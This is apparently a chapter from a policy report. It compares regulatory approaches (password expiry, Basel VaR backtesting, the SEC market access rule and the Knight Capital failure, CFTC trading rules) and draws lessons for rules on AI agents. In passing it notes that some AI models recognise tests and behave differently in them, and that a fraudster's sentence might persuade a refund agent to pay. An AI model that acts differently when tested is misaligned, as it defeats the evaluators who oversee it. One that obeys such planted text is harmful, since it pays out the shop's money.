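In April 1985 the US Department of Defense (1985) published its *Password Management Guideline*, to which ACM Queue traces many of today's password rules. In May the agency now called NIST issued a federal standard, Burrows's *Password Usage* (1985). Its examples of suitable password lifetimes ranged from a year for systems that needed little protection to a month for the most sensitive.

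Password expiry was supposed to shut out anyone who had stolen a password and to limit the time available for guessing one. If an attacker can make *R* guesses a day, a password lasts *L* days, and there are *S* equally likely passwords, the chance of guessing it before it expires is about *L × R / S*, so halving the lifetime halves the chance.

A list of compliant settings from CSUSM, a California state university, shows this reasoning. A password could last 90 days if three failed log-ins locked the account for 25 minutes, or 180 days if they locked it for 50 minutes. Both settings allow an attacker the same 15,552 guesses over the password's life. The 90-day limit had no special merit, since a longer lockout gave the same protection without bothering anyone who typed the password correctly. But it is easy to copy a number without the calculation behind it. A Defense Department control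 reproduced in STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1* simply told administrators to make users change their passwords at least every 90 days.

The formula also assumes that people choose passwords at random and that each new password is unrelated to the old one. Adams and Sasse found in 1999 that half of their questionnaire respondents used related passwords. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) were the first to measure how much this helped an attacker. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* reports their tests on real accounts from their own university, where passwords expired every three months.

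The university gave the researchers 51,141 hashes (the scrambled form in which a server stores passwords) from 10,374 closed accounts, without the owners' names. They cracked 31,075 of these, and 7,752 accounts were usable because they included a cracked password that the owner had later replaced. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and tries to guess a newer one. Their program made small changes to the old password, such as raising a digit by one, replacing "!" with "@" or moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes to try first, and measured the program's success on the rest.

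When the attacker could test guesses offline, without a server to limit them, the program found the newer password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker guessing at a log-in page could break 17% of accounts with a list of 50 changes, using fewer than five guesses on average. The offline success rate rose to 63% for users who had made such changes before. Schneier's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* gives the example of "tarheels#11" becoming "tarheels#111".

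The sample probably overstates the problem, because Zhang and colleagues had to leave out accounts whose passwords they could not crack. But even if all the excluded accounts had resisted, the offline attack would still have broken about 31% of the total. The study also shows that expiry did some good, because an attacker limited to ten guesses failed on 82% of the accounts tested. That attacker might still have been reading someone's e-mail for three months before the password expired. The researchers had no comparison group whose passwords never expired, so they could not tell whether expiry also led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. They concluded that it might be best to abolish expiry, and perhaps ask for much stronger passwords in return.

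NIST reversed its position in June 2017. It advised organisations not to require periodic password changes, and to force a change only when there was evidence that someone had obtained the password. It also told them to check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones. In its 2025 revision, fifteen years after the experiment, NIST changed the wording on periodic changes from "should not" to "shall not".

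### Where the password rule survived, and why

Password expiry remained in many documents that NIST did not control. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, 2018) described it as common at universities and government organisations. After 2017, the Defense Department's security settings for Windows 10 still required a new password every 60 days.

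The payment card standard, PCI DSS, also kept the rule. PCI SSC published version 4.0 almost five years after NIST's reversal, and the current text still requires a change every 90 days where users log in with only a password. A firm can avoid this by adding a second factor, such as a code from a phone, or by continuously analysing the security of its accounts and adjusting access accordingly. The rule now applies much less widely, because PCI DSS requires a second factor for all access to the systems that hold card data. But a small shop with a password-only system elsewhere in scope will find it easiest to leave the 90-day setting on.

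Several things probably kept the rule in use. NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies, and everyone else adopts them by choice or by contract, so each organisation that had copied the 90-day limit had to notice the reversal and amend its own policy. A security manager who did so early risked an argument with an auditor working from an older checklist. Auditors can check an expiry setting in seconds, but need much longer to judge whether a firm can detect stolen passwords. A manager who drops the rule may also take the blame for the next break-in, while the employees who have to keep changing their passwords have no say in whether it stays.

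The 90-day rule did well on two of the three tests of survival, because it still applied to new systems and anyone could check it. It failed the third because it no longer did much to reduce harm, and its success on the first two made that failure easy to overlook.

### Why the two rules diverged

Part of the answer is that software can generate a new, unrelated key at every renewal, while people have to remember their passwords. A shop that renews its certificate with the old key makes the same mistake as the user with "tarheels#111", and a thief who has that key can keep using it.

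The institutions differed too. Browser makers can refuse a certificate that breaks the rules, but nobody could make thousands of employers delete a line from their password policies. Browser makers also have better evidence, because issuers enter nearly all public certificates in open logs, where anyone can look up how long they last and who issued them. Evidence on passwords depended on one university's willingness to share its old password hashes. The Forum holds ballots continually, and its members can still change the schedule if a stage goes badly, whereas NIST's last two password guidelines came eight years apart.

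Two cases are too few to show which of these advantages matters most, but the certificate rules suggest that a specific number can stay current if someone has the power, the information and a routine for changing it. For AI agents, the routine is the easiest to set up, and the publisher of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, already revises it every quarter. The power is harder to get. A payment service could refuse requests from agents whose operators break a rule, much as a browser refuses a bad certificate, but nobody has that kind of control over everything an agent does.

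### Objections from those without a vote

This system gives browser makers a great deal of control. Website operators bear most of the burden of shorter certificate lifetimes but have no vote in the Forum, though they can join its discussions. Four companies cast all the browser-side votes in 2025, and Apple had shown five years earlier that one browser maker could force a change alone. Google also issues certificates, so it has a say in whether competing issuers can stay in business. New browser makers cannot count on being admitted. The CA/Browser Forum's list of ballots includes a failed vote on ZT Browser's membership and a "temporary moratorium" on new browser-side members.

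So far, browser makers' interests have mostly matched those of their users, who want safe connections, but nothing in the Forum's rules ensures that this will last. A regulator who gave the same deciding vote over AI agent rules to the few companies that supply the leading models would have more reason to worry, because those companies would be writing rules for their own products.

Small operators have a more immediate complaint. Heaton (2026), in *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year*, points out that a firm's website probably already renews its certificate automatically, but its phone system, factory machines and payment terminals may depend on someone remembering to renew theirs once a year. A firm can set up a private issuer for equipment that only its own staff use, since the Forum's rules cover only publicly trusted certificates, but many small firms would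 have to pay for the expertise.

The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, one of the five that abstained in 2025, warned that websites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption. *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, published by AppViewX, which sells certificate software, explains that browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small notice in the address bar for an unencrypted site. An operator who keeps missing renewals might therefore lose fewer visitors by dropping the certificate, and anyone who typed a password into the site would then be less safe than under the old 398-day limit.

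The Forum has tried to make automation easier. Most automatic methods need access to the shop's web server or address records at every renewal, and some operators do not want to give a program that access. In October 2025 members approved a method that lets a shop add a single unchanging entry to its address records by hand, after which its software can renew certificates without changing those records.

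## Bank capital models judged by their results

The CA/Browser Forum keeps its certificate rules current by repeatedly rewriting them. In 1996, bank supervisors adopted a rule that could stay the same while banks' models changed. A bank could forecast its possible losses with any model its supervisor accepted, and the supervisor then compared the forecasts with the bank's actual losses. The rule is one of the clearest examples of an outcome-based requirement, and the financial crisis of 2007–2009 tested it severely.

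### One test for every model

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of supervisors from the major economies, sets minimum standards for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Member countries write these standards into their own law. In January 1996 the Committee extended them to market risk, which its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defines as the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Banks had until the end of 1997 to comply and could either follow a standardised calculation or use their own internal models if they met certain standards of risk management (Basel Committee media release, 1996).

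The models had to produce a figure called value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of €10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in 100. The figure does not show how much more it might lose on that day. The bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its ten-day VaR by at least three.

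Banks calculated value at risk (VaR) in quite different ways. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks. Three replayed past price changes on their current holdings, one did the same with an adjustment for recent volatility, and one fitted a statistical distribution and simulated from it. Supervisors could apply the same test to all five because it used only the forecasts and the results. In 2011, US supervisors added separate guidance on how banks should manage their models.

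### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out the test. Every quarter, the bank counts the "exceptions" over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days), which are the days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. If its 99% forecast is sound, it should find about 2.5 exceptions.

For this count, the Committee had to decide what to treat as a result. It used one-day forecasts because a bank's holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Trading income also includes fees, which can hide a loss on the holdings. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with actual profits and losses and once with the profits and losses they would have made if they had left the previous evening's holdings unchanged.

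A bank falls into one of three zones depending on its number of exceptions. Up to four exceptions is green, and the multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine is yellow, and the multiplier normally rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. Ten or more is red, and the multiplier goes to 4. A bank with a ten-day VaR of €30 million would need €90 million of capital in the green zone, €102 million after five exceptions and €120 million in the red zone. The supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

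Luck plays a large part in the count. If each day is independent and the true chance of an exception is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the Committee's figures for each zone gives the following:

| Share of days the forecast really covers | Expected exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
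|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model lands outside the green zone about one time in nine. If losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the model lands in the green zone 44% of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model whose VaR covers losses on 97% of days instead of 99% sets VaR, and therefore the bank's capital, about a fifth too low. That model still has a one-in-eight chance of landing in the green zone.

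The Committee knew that no single cut-off would catch most poor models without also punishing many good ones, so it created the yellow zone. A bank in that zone could avoid the higher multiplier by showing that its model was sound and that it had been unlucky. More data would have made it easier to tell good models from bad ones, but the Committee also wanted to test banks regularly, so it compromised on a year of data.

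### From 2007 to 2009

In the third quarter of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its 99% forecast on 16 days, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A sound forecast would have produced fewer than one such day, or exception, on average. These were the bank's first exceptions since 1998, so it had gone at least 2,100 trading days without one. That record should have looked suspicious, since a true 99% forecast has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of such a run. The backtest penalised banks only for too many exceptions, so a bank with implausibly few still got a perfect score.

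The five US banks had a similar history. Before June 2007 they had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice what a 99% forecast required, partly because fee income inflated the results. During the crisis, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. O'Brien and Szerszen found that most of the banks would still have passed a test over the whole period, because years of excessive caution offset the crisis exceptions in the average. For example, a bank with no exceptions in 1,500 calm days and 20 in the next 500 would have an overall rate of exactly 1%.

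The banks' forecasts adapted slowly because they relied on one to five years of past prices, and some banks updated the data only once a quarter. When markets became more volatile, data from the calm years still dominated the calculation. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each bank's own profits and losses, giving more weight to recent results. This model had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' forecasts, and its exceptions did not cluster. However, its risk estimates tended to rise too much after a single large loss, and it could not show which holdings were causing the risk.

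Studies of other banks or periods found much the same. *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* (Tran and Tran) found that seven large international banks had overstated their risk before and after the crisis, with mixed results during it. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) extended the US study beyond the crisis and found that the banks had become too cautious again. Berkowitz and O'Brien had already reported in 2002 that six US banks mostly overstated their risk between 1998 and 2000, but that exceptions clustered after Russia's default in August 1998.

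The count ignored the timing of exceptions, so four in one week gave the same green result as four spread over a year. After the worst of the losses had happened, *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009) reported that research at North Carolina State University had found that regulators' tests could not detect a VaR that failed to follow large market swings.

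The count also ignored the size of the losses. The Committee had advised supervisors to worry more about an exception far above the forecast, but its multipliers depended only on the number of exceptions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) puts UBS's write-downs at about $42.8 billion by mid-2008. About half came from the safest slices of securities built out of US mortgage debt. UBS held $50 billion of these slices, which had the top credit rating and were considered virtually risk-free by the market. The Commission found that the managers responsible had trusted the bank's risk controls and kept buying in the second quarter of 2007. It also blamed poor data systems and over-optimistic stress scenarios, so a better backtest alone would probably not have prevented the losses.

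The penalty came late and was too small. A bank's multiplier rose only after the bank had suffered the losses, when raising capital was hardest, and it could rise by no more than a third. The Committee had designed the increases to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard. At the two worst US banks, the average VaR in the crisis was less than 30% of what a correct 99% forecast would have been, so VaR would have had to more than triple to meet that standard.

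The Committee had foreseen part of this in 1996, when it wrote that sudden changes in market behaviour could affect any VaR model, and that even an accurate model could quickly produce ten exceptions after a major shift. It regarded this as a rare excuse for a red result, but the years after a major shift were also when banks most needed the capital.

### What supervisors changed

The Committee issued quick fixes in July 2009 and a full replacement in January 2016, which it finalised in January 2019. Bankers call the replacement the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Banks can still use any model under the FRTB, but it changes how the models are judged.

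The main measure is now expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the VaR threshold. Two banks with the same VaR of €10 million could have expected shortfalls of €12 million and €200 million. Estimating expected shortfall as accurately as VaR takes more data, because it is an average of rare events. O'Brien and Szerszen's own estimates of expected shortfall, based on the banks' past results, were close before the crisis but too low during it.

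The FRTB also added a profit-and-loss attribution test for each trading desk, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026) explains. The test checks whether a bank's risk model oversimplifies the desk's holdings by comparing the daily profit and loss the model calculates with the desk's own figures. One statistic measures whether the two series rise and fall together, and another measures whether gains and losses of each size are about equally common in both. Under the Committee's standard, a desk that fails either part must return to the standardised calculation. The test can use every trading day, so it yields evidence much faster than a count of rare losses, but a model that represents current holdings accurately can still underestimate future market moves.

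Another new rule lets banks model only the risks for which there is enough evidence. A bank may model the price of a bond, for example, only if it can point to at least 100 real prices in the past year, or 24 with no long gaps between them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, has proposed requiring fewer prices for some less frequently traded assets and proportionately fewer for securities less than a year old.

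Twenty years after the crisis began, many of these changes are still not in force:

- **European Union.** The new rules apply from 1 January 2027, after two postponements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) makes the attribution test a monitoring tool only, until the end of 2029, because desks were failing it even where their models may have been sound. Further changes are likely, since Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the Commission was still preparing its final reforms.
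- **United Kingdom.** The standardised calculation applies from 1 January 2027 and internal models from 1 January 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority has proposed that the attribution test should not bind for the first three years.
- **United States.** The proposal of March 2026 makes the standardised calculation the default and allows internal models only with approval, desk by desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution Banking Agencies Propose Major Capital Overhaul Again* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported.
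- **Canada and Japan.** Both had already introduced the new standards by mid-2024.

Few banks now want to use their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority called the number of applications "surprisingly small". The European Commission describes a vicious circle in which few banks use models, so few companies sell the price data that models need, so capital requirements for modelled risks stay high. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that even UBS, which already works under the new rules, has chosen the standardised calculation, as has Bank of Montreal. In November, Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect the latest reforms to bring only a few desks back to models.

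The 1996 rule passed two of the three tests of survival, because its text fitted every kind of model and a supervisor could check the result with simple arithmetic. It failed the third because a good score in calm markets did little to ensure that banks had enough capital for a crisis. None of the studies compares similar banks with and without the rule, so they cannot show how much worse the losses might have been without it.

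### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Banks had exceptions to count because even a sound model produces two or three a year. Safety rules for AI agents may need to limit much rarer failures, in which case the regulator's only evidence may be a run of successes.

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

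(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the limit in the shop's sample requirement on wrongful refunds, the agent needs about 30,000 clean refunds. With any higher failure rate, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. A limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean refunds, or about 474,000 refunds in total if one of them is a failure.

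Such a test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 200,000 refunds is twice as safe as the limit of 1 in 100,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 refunds without a failure. It would have to be ten times as safe as required to have a 74% chance. A regulator who allowed a few failures would reject fewer good agents but would need even more trials.

The formula also assumes that the future will resemble the trials. Applied to UBS's 2,100 days without an exception, it puts the daily chance of one below 1 in 700. In the following quarter, exceptions occurred on about one day in four. The rate of wrongful refunds can rise just as abruptly when a fraudster finds a sentence that persuades the agent to pay. Tests before release are also less reliable because some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

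### When a new version restarts the count

If the shop handles 200 refunds a day, it needs 150 days to collect 30,000 and more than four years to collect 300,000. A model that stays in service for fourteen months would handle about 85,000, enough to show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 28,000. The shop would have to replace the model before it could show a lower rate. If a new framework or revised instructions also restart the count, the shop may never collect even 30,000.

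A large provider that runs the same agent for thousands of shops could reach 300,000 refunds in a day. But those refunds would be far from independent, because a trick that worked in one shop would work in all of them. The provider would also have to wait to learn which refunds were wrongful, whereas a bank knows its trading result by the next day.

A regulator could let developers pool evidence across versions. If the old version completed 200,000 refunds without a failure and the new one completed 100,000, the developer could count all 300,000, provided that both versions have the same failure rate. A cautious regulator might count each old refund as half, which gives 200,000 and an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 67,000. The discount is a guess about how much has changed. Pooling is easier to defend when a developer replaces only the tool protocol than when it replaces the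 model. The developer can compare the two versions by running them on the same stored cases, but this doesn't test situations missing from those cases.

New versions can also start with a low cap on each refund. After *n* clean refunds, the upper bound on the average loss per refund is about 3/*n* times the cap. With a cap of €50, the bound falls to one cent after 15,000 clean refunds, or 75 days at the shop. With a cap of €200, it takes 60,000. The payment service can enforce the cap whatever the agent does, so a data-layer requirement limits the damage while evidence accumulates. But a patient fraudster may wait for the cap to rise. Staged release also offers less protection against harms with no natural cap, such as deleting the customer database, because the first occurrence can do the full damage.

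Near misses provide evidence faster because they are more common than failures. Suppose the payment service blocks 99 of every 100 wrongful refunds that the agent requests. A loss rate of 1 in 100,000 then corresponds to one wrongful request in every 1,000 refunds, and 3,000 refunds without a wrongful request are enough to show a rate below that. The Basel Committee similarly invited banks to test additional confidence levels. A 95% forecast should produce 12 or 13 exceptions a year, which makes errors easier to detect. But a model that is right about moderately bad days can still be wrong about disastrous ones. In the same way, a new version of the agent might make fewer wrongful requests, but the payment service might block a smaller share of them.

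Liability after the event avoids the counting problem, because the operator pays for the harm whichever version caused it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission held UBS responsible for its failures of risk assessment while accepting that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. Liability gives operators a reason to be careful even where no test can measure the risk, but it works only if the victim can trace the harm and the operator can afford to pay. Banks have to hold capital in advance partly because a failed bank cannot cover its losses, and a small company whose agent causes a large loss would be in the same position. Compulsory insurance could help, but the insurer would have to set a premium for a new version with no record.

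## Trading algorithms checked at the point of order

Trading programs can do damage within minutes, so a check made after the losses, such as a bank's backtest, can come too late. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires stockbrokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. The rule is a data-layer requirement that applies where the order leaves the broker, whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent produced it.

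### Why brokers do the checking

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so other investors have to trade through a broker. By 2010 many brokers let hedge funds and other large customers send orders electronically under the brokers' identifiers. Some of these orders bypassed the brokers' systems, and some brokers did not check them at all, a practice known as "naked" access. A broker was legally responsible for every trade under its identifier but might not know what its customers were buying.

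The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes it might take someone to notice. The SEC also had in mind the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

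Under the rule, a broker's systems must automatically apply these checks:

| Check | What the broker must prevent |
|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Orders that would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit |
| Price and size limits | Orders outside set limits, such as 2 shares at $2,000 when the trader meant 2,000 shares at $2 |
| Duplicates | Orders that appear to repeat earlier ones by mistake |
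| Trading rules | Orders that break a rule which applies before the trade, such as a halt in trading |
| Restricted securities | Orders for anything the broker or customer may not trade |
| Authorised users | Use of the trading system by people or accounts the broker has not approved |

The broker must count orders against the credit limit when it sends them, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before the first trades are reported back. It may discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade, if it keeps checking that its estimates of that likelihood are accurate. Price and size limits can cover a short period as well as a single order. A limit on the total over a short period could have stopped the fraudster who split €950 into five refunds of €190.

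The rule sets no numerical limits. The controls must be "reasonably designed", and a broker for small investors may set different limits from one that serves high-frequency traders. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule prescribes the types of check, as a design rule would, but relies on a process-based requirement to keep their settings sensible.

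The broker must also keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from another company, but not from the customer whose orders it checks or that customer's affiliates. Only the broker's staff may change the limits. The SEC argued that otherwise the customer would in effect be policing itself. A broker can hand some regulatory checks, but not the credit, price and size limits, to another registered broker that knows the customer better.

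Some commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could treat all incoming orders alike. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept responsibility for the checks with the brokers, who bear the immediate financial risk of each order.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. It began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

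SMARS had an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

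Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, orders for the new programme reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders to fill customor orders that were already complete. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

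In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices.

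### Which checks were missing

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before SMARS, the program that contained the fault. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. SMARS inherited a limit on prices, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. A check at the point of order works only if it comes after the last program that can create or change an order.

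Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop trading. On average, its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped SMARS almost at once. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades. The screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

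On paper, Knight had done much of what the rule asked. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were good enough. But the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Its chief executive signed the required certificate in March 2012 but, because of a drafting error, certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

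Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. A bigger fine would probably not have made the firm more careful, since its trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty. Knight had overlooked the risk, so it was not weighing what a failure could cost.

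The rule's wording applied well to SMARS, and the SEC easily showed which parts Knight had broken. But it was harder to check compliance before anything went wrong, because "reasonably designed" left the first judgement to Knight's own staff. An inspector could have learned more from a test in which SMARS sent a large number of dummy orders and Knight had to show what would stop them.

Knight's failure is poor evidence about how well the checks work, since the important ones were missing. There is also no good count of the losses the rule has prevented at other firms, because a blocked order might have been a disaster or a harmless typing error.

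Some brokers still implement the rule badly. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, which supervises US brokers, describes firms that have unreasonable capital and credit limits, use outside suppliers' controls without understanding them, or let an exchange set the limits alone. These findings apply equally to AI agents that trade. A broker that let a customer's agent set its own credit limit would break the rule, however capable the agent was.

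### A more detailed rule for futures

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, still had rules from the days when traders shouted orders across a trading floor. One rule required traders to record certain orders in "non-erasable ink". By October 2014, more than 95% of futures trading on exchanges was electronic, and automated systems were involved in over 60% of the volume. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) proposed to update these rules.

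The proposal required checks by the trading firm, by the broker that handled its orders, and by the exchange. Trading firms would have to limit the price and size of orders and the number of messages and trades in a given time, and have a way to cancel orders. But firms could choose their own limits, as Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC proposes rules on automated trading* (2015) points out. The SEC's rule was similar in this respect.

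The CFTC also wanted to regulate how firms developed their algorithms. Firms would have to test the algorithms before use, monitor them in real time and keep their source code in a repository. The CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect the code "for any reason", according to a summary co-written by Selig. Some firms that traded only their own money would have to register with the CFTC for the first time.

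Trading firms and exchanges objected strongly, above all to handing over source code without a subpoena. In November 2016 the CFTC issued a revised proposal that required checks at two levels instead of three. It also required the commissioners to vote before staff could demand any code. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*, chairman Timothy Massad defended this as stricter than normal practice, under which staff needed neither a subpoena nor a vote to see records that firms had to keep.

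*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) replied that the CFTC could already subpoena source code. It argued that the new procedure would be no faster, since both required a vote, and that the owner would lose the chance to challenge the demand. Giancarlo doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, citing break-ins at other federal agencies, and warned that foreign governments would demand the same access from American technology companies.

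His practical objection matters most for AI agents. A firm that bought its trading software would be legally responsible for handing over code it did not have, and would need a new certificate from the supplier after every material change. A firm whose agent uses another company's model might have to request certificates constantly. The agent's code would also be less informative, because it would show how the framework calls the model and which tools the agent can use, but the choice of trades would depend largely on the model's training.

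### Withdrawal and replacement

The commissioners voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the proposal. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), chairman Heath Tarbert argued that the proposal would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, even though futures volumes had since grown by more than half and computers had become far more powerful. Commissioner Brian Quintenz agreed that prescriptive requirements quickly become obsolete, and thought that exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons of their own to control these risks.

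Neither Tarbert nor Quintenz named an outdated control on the 2015 list. The SEC's 2010 rule also included limits on price and order size, and exchanges still used such controls in 2020. Tarbert's argument is stronger against the parts of the proposal on how firms wrote and tested their software. Knight is also a poor example for Quintenz, because it had $460 million of its own money at stake and still did not connect a $2 million limit to its trading system.

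The replacement was much shorter. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) requires each exchange to do three things:

- adopt rules for traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading;
- run its own checks on all electronic orders before they can trade;
- tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption.

An exchange can comply with the first two principles by adopting rules and checks that are "reasonably designed". The CFTC deliberately left "market disruption" undefined in the rule itself so that exchanges could apply the principles differently as markets changed. The commissioners voted four to one to adopt the principles on 8 December 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020).

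Supporters argued that exchanges understand their own systems best. The exchange operator ICE said that markets differ in what counts as a disruption, so each needs its own thresholds. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thought the principles were too vague to enforce and doubted that exchanges' interests matched the public's. The CFTC replied that it had enforced broad principles before, for example against the Options Clearing Corporation in 2019.

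In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) supported the principles as a first step, mainly because they required exchanges to set rules for traders, but he wanted the CFTC to remain free to prescribe specific controls later. He had voted against withdrawing the old proposal because he thought parts of it were worth keeping.

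Rostin Behnam cast the only vote against the principles. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, Behnam (2020) concluded that they merely wrote down what exchanges already did, since the CFTC had said that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. He also feared that the vague wording would give the CFTC a "blank check" to reinterpret the rule after the next failure. In June he had pointed out that the CFTC had also called its 2015 proposal principles-based, and that some commenters had thought it too principles-based.

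In autumn 2019, the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the surge, but his opponents could point out that the exchange tightened its own rules without waiting for the CFTC.

His strongest criticism concerned 20 April 2020, when the price of a US oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in twenty minutes and settled below zero for the first time. The fall triggered automatic safeguards of the type discussed in the 2015 proposal. The CFTC withdrew that proposal two months later, before its staff could properly study how well the safeguards had worked. Such a study could have provided evidence about harm, which both sides lacked.

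### Harm from orders that pass every check

A broker's system can reject an order that is too large or badly priced, but it would let through an ordinary order that does harm only in combination with others. US regulators' report on the Flash Crash warned that a program carrying out one large sale can cause extreme price movements, especially if it ignores the price, and that other programs can make matters worse by reacting. Regulators who studied sudden swings in the US Treasury market on 15 October 2014 noted that a firm's abrupt change of strategy can make it harder for others to trade, even if its software works perfectly.

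Manipulation is also hard to detect from single orders. A trader might secretly buy from himself to make a share seem popular, and each order would look normal. The SEC's rule requires brokers to send reports of completed trades to their surveillance staff immediately, but lets the staff check for manipulation later. Even then, a broker may see only the combined trades of another broker's customers, and a trader who uses several brokers can split a suspicious pattern among them.

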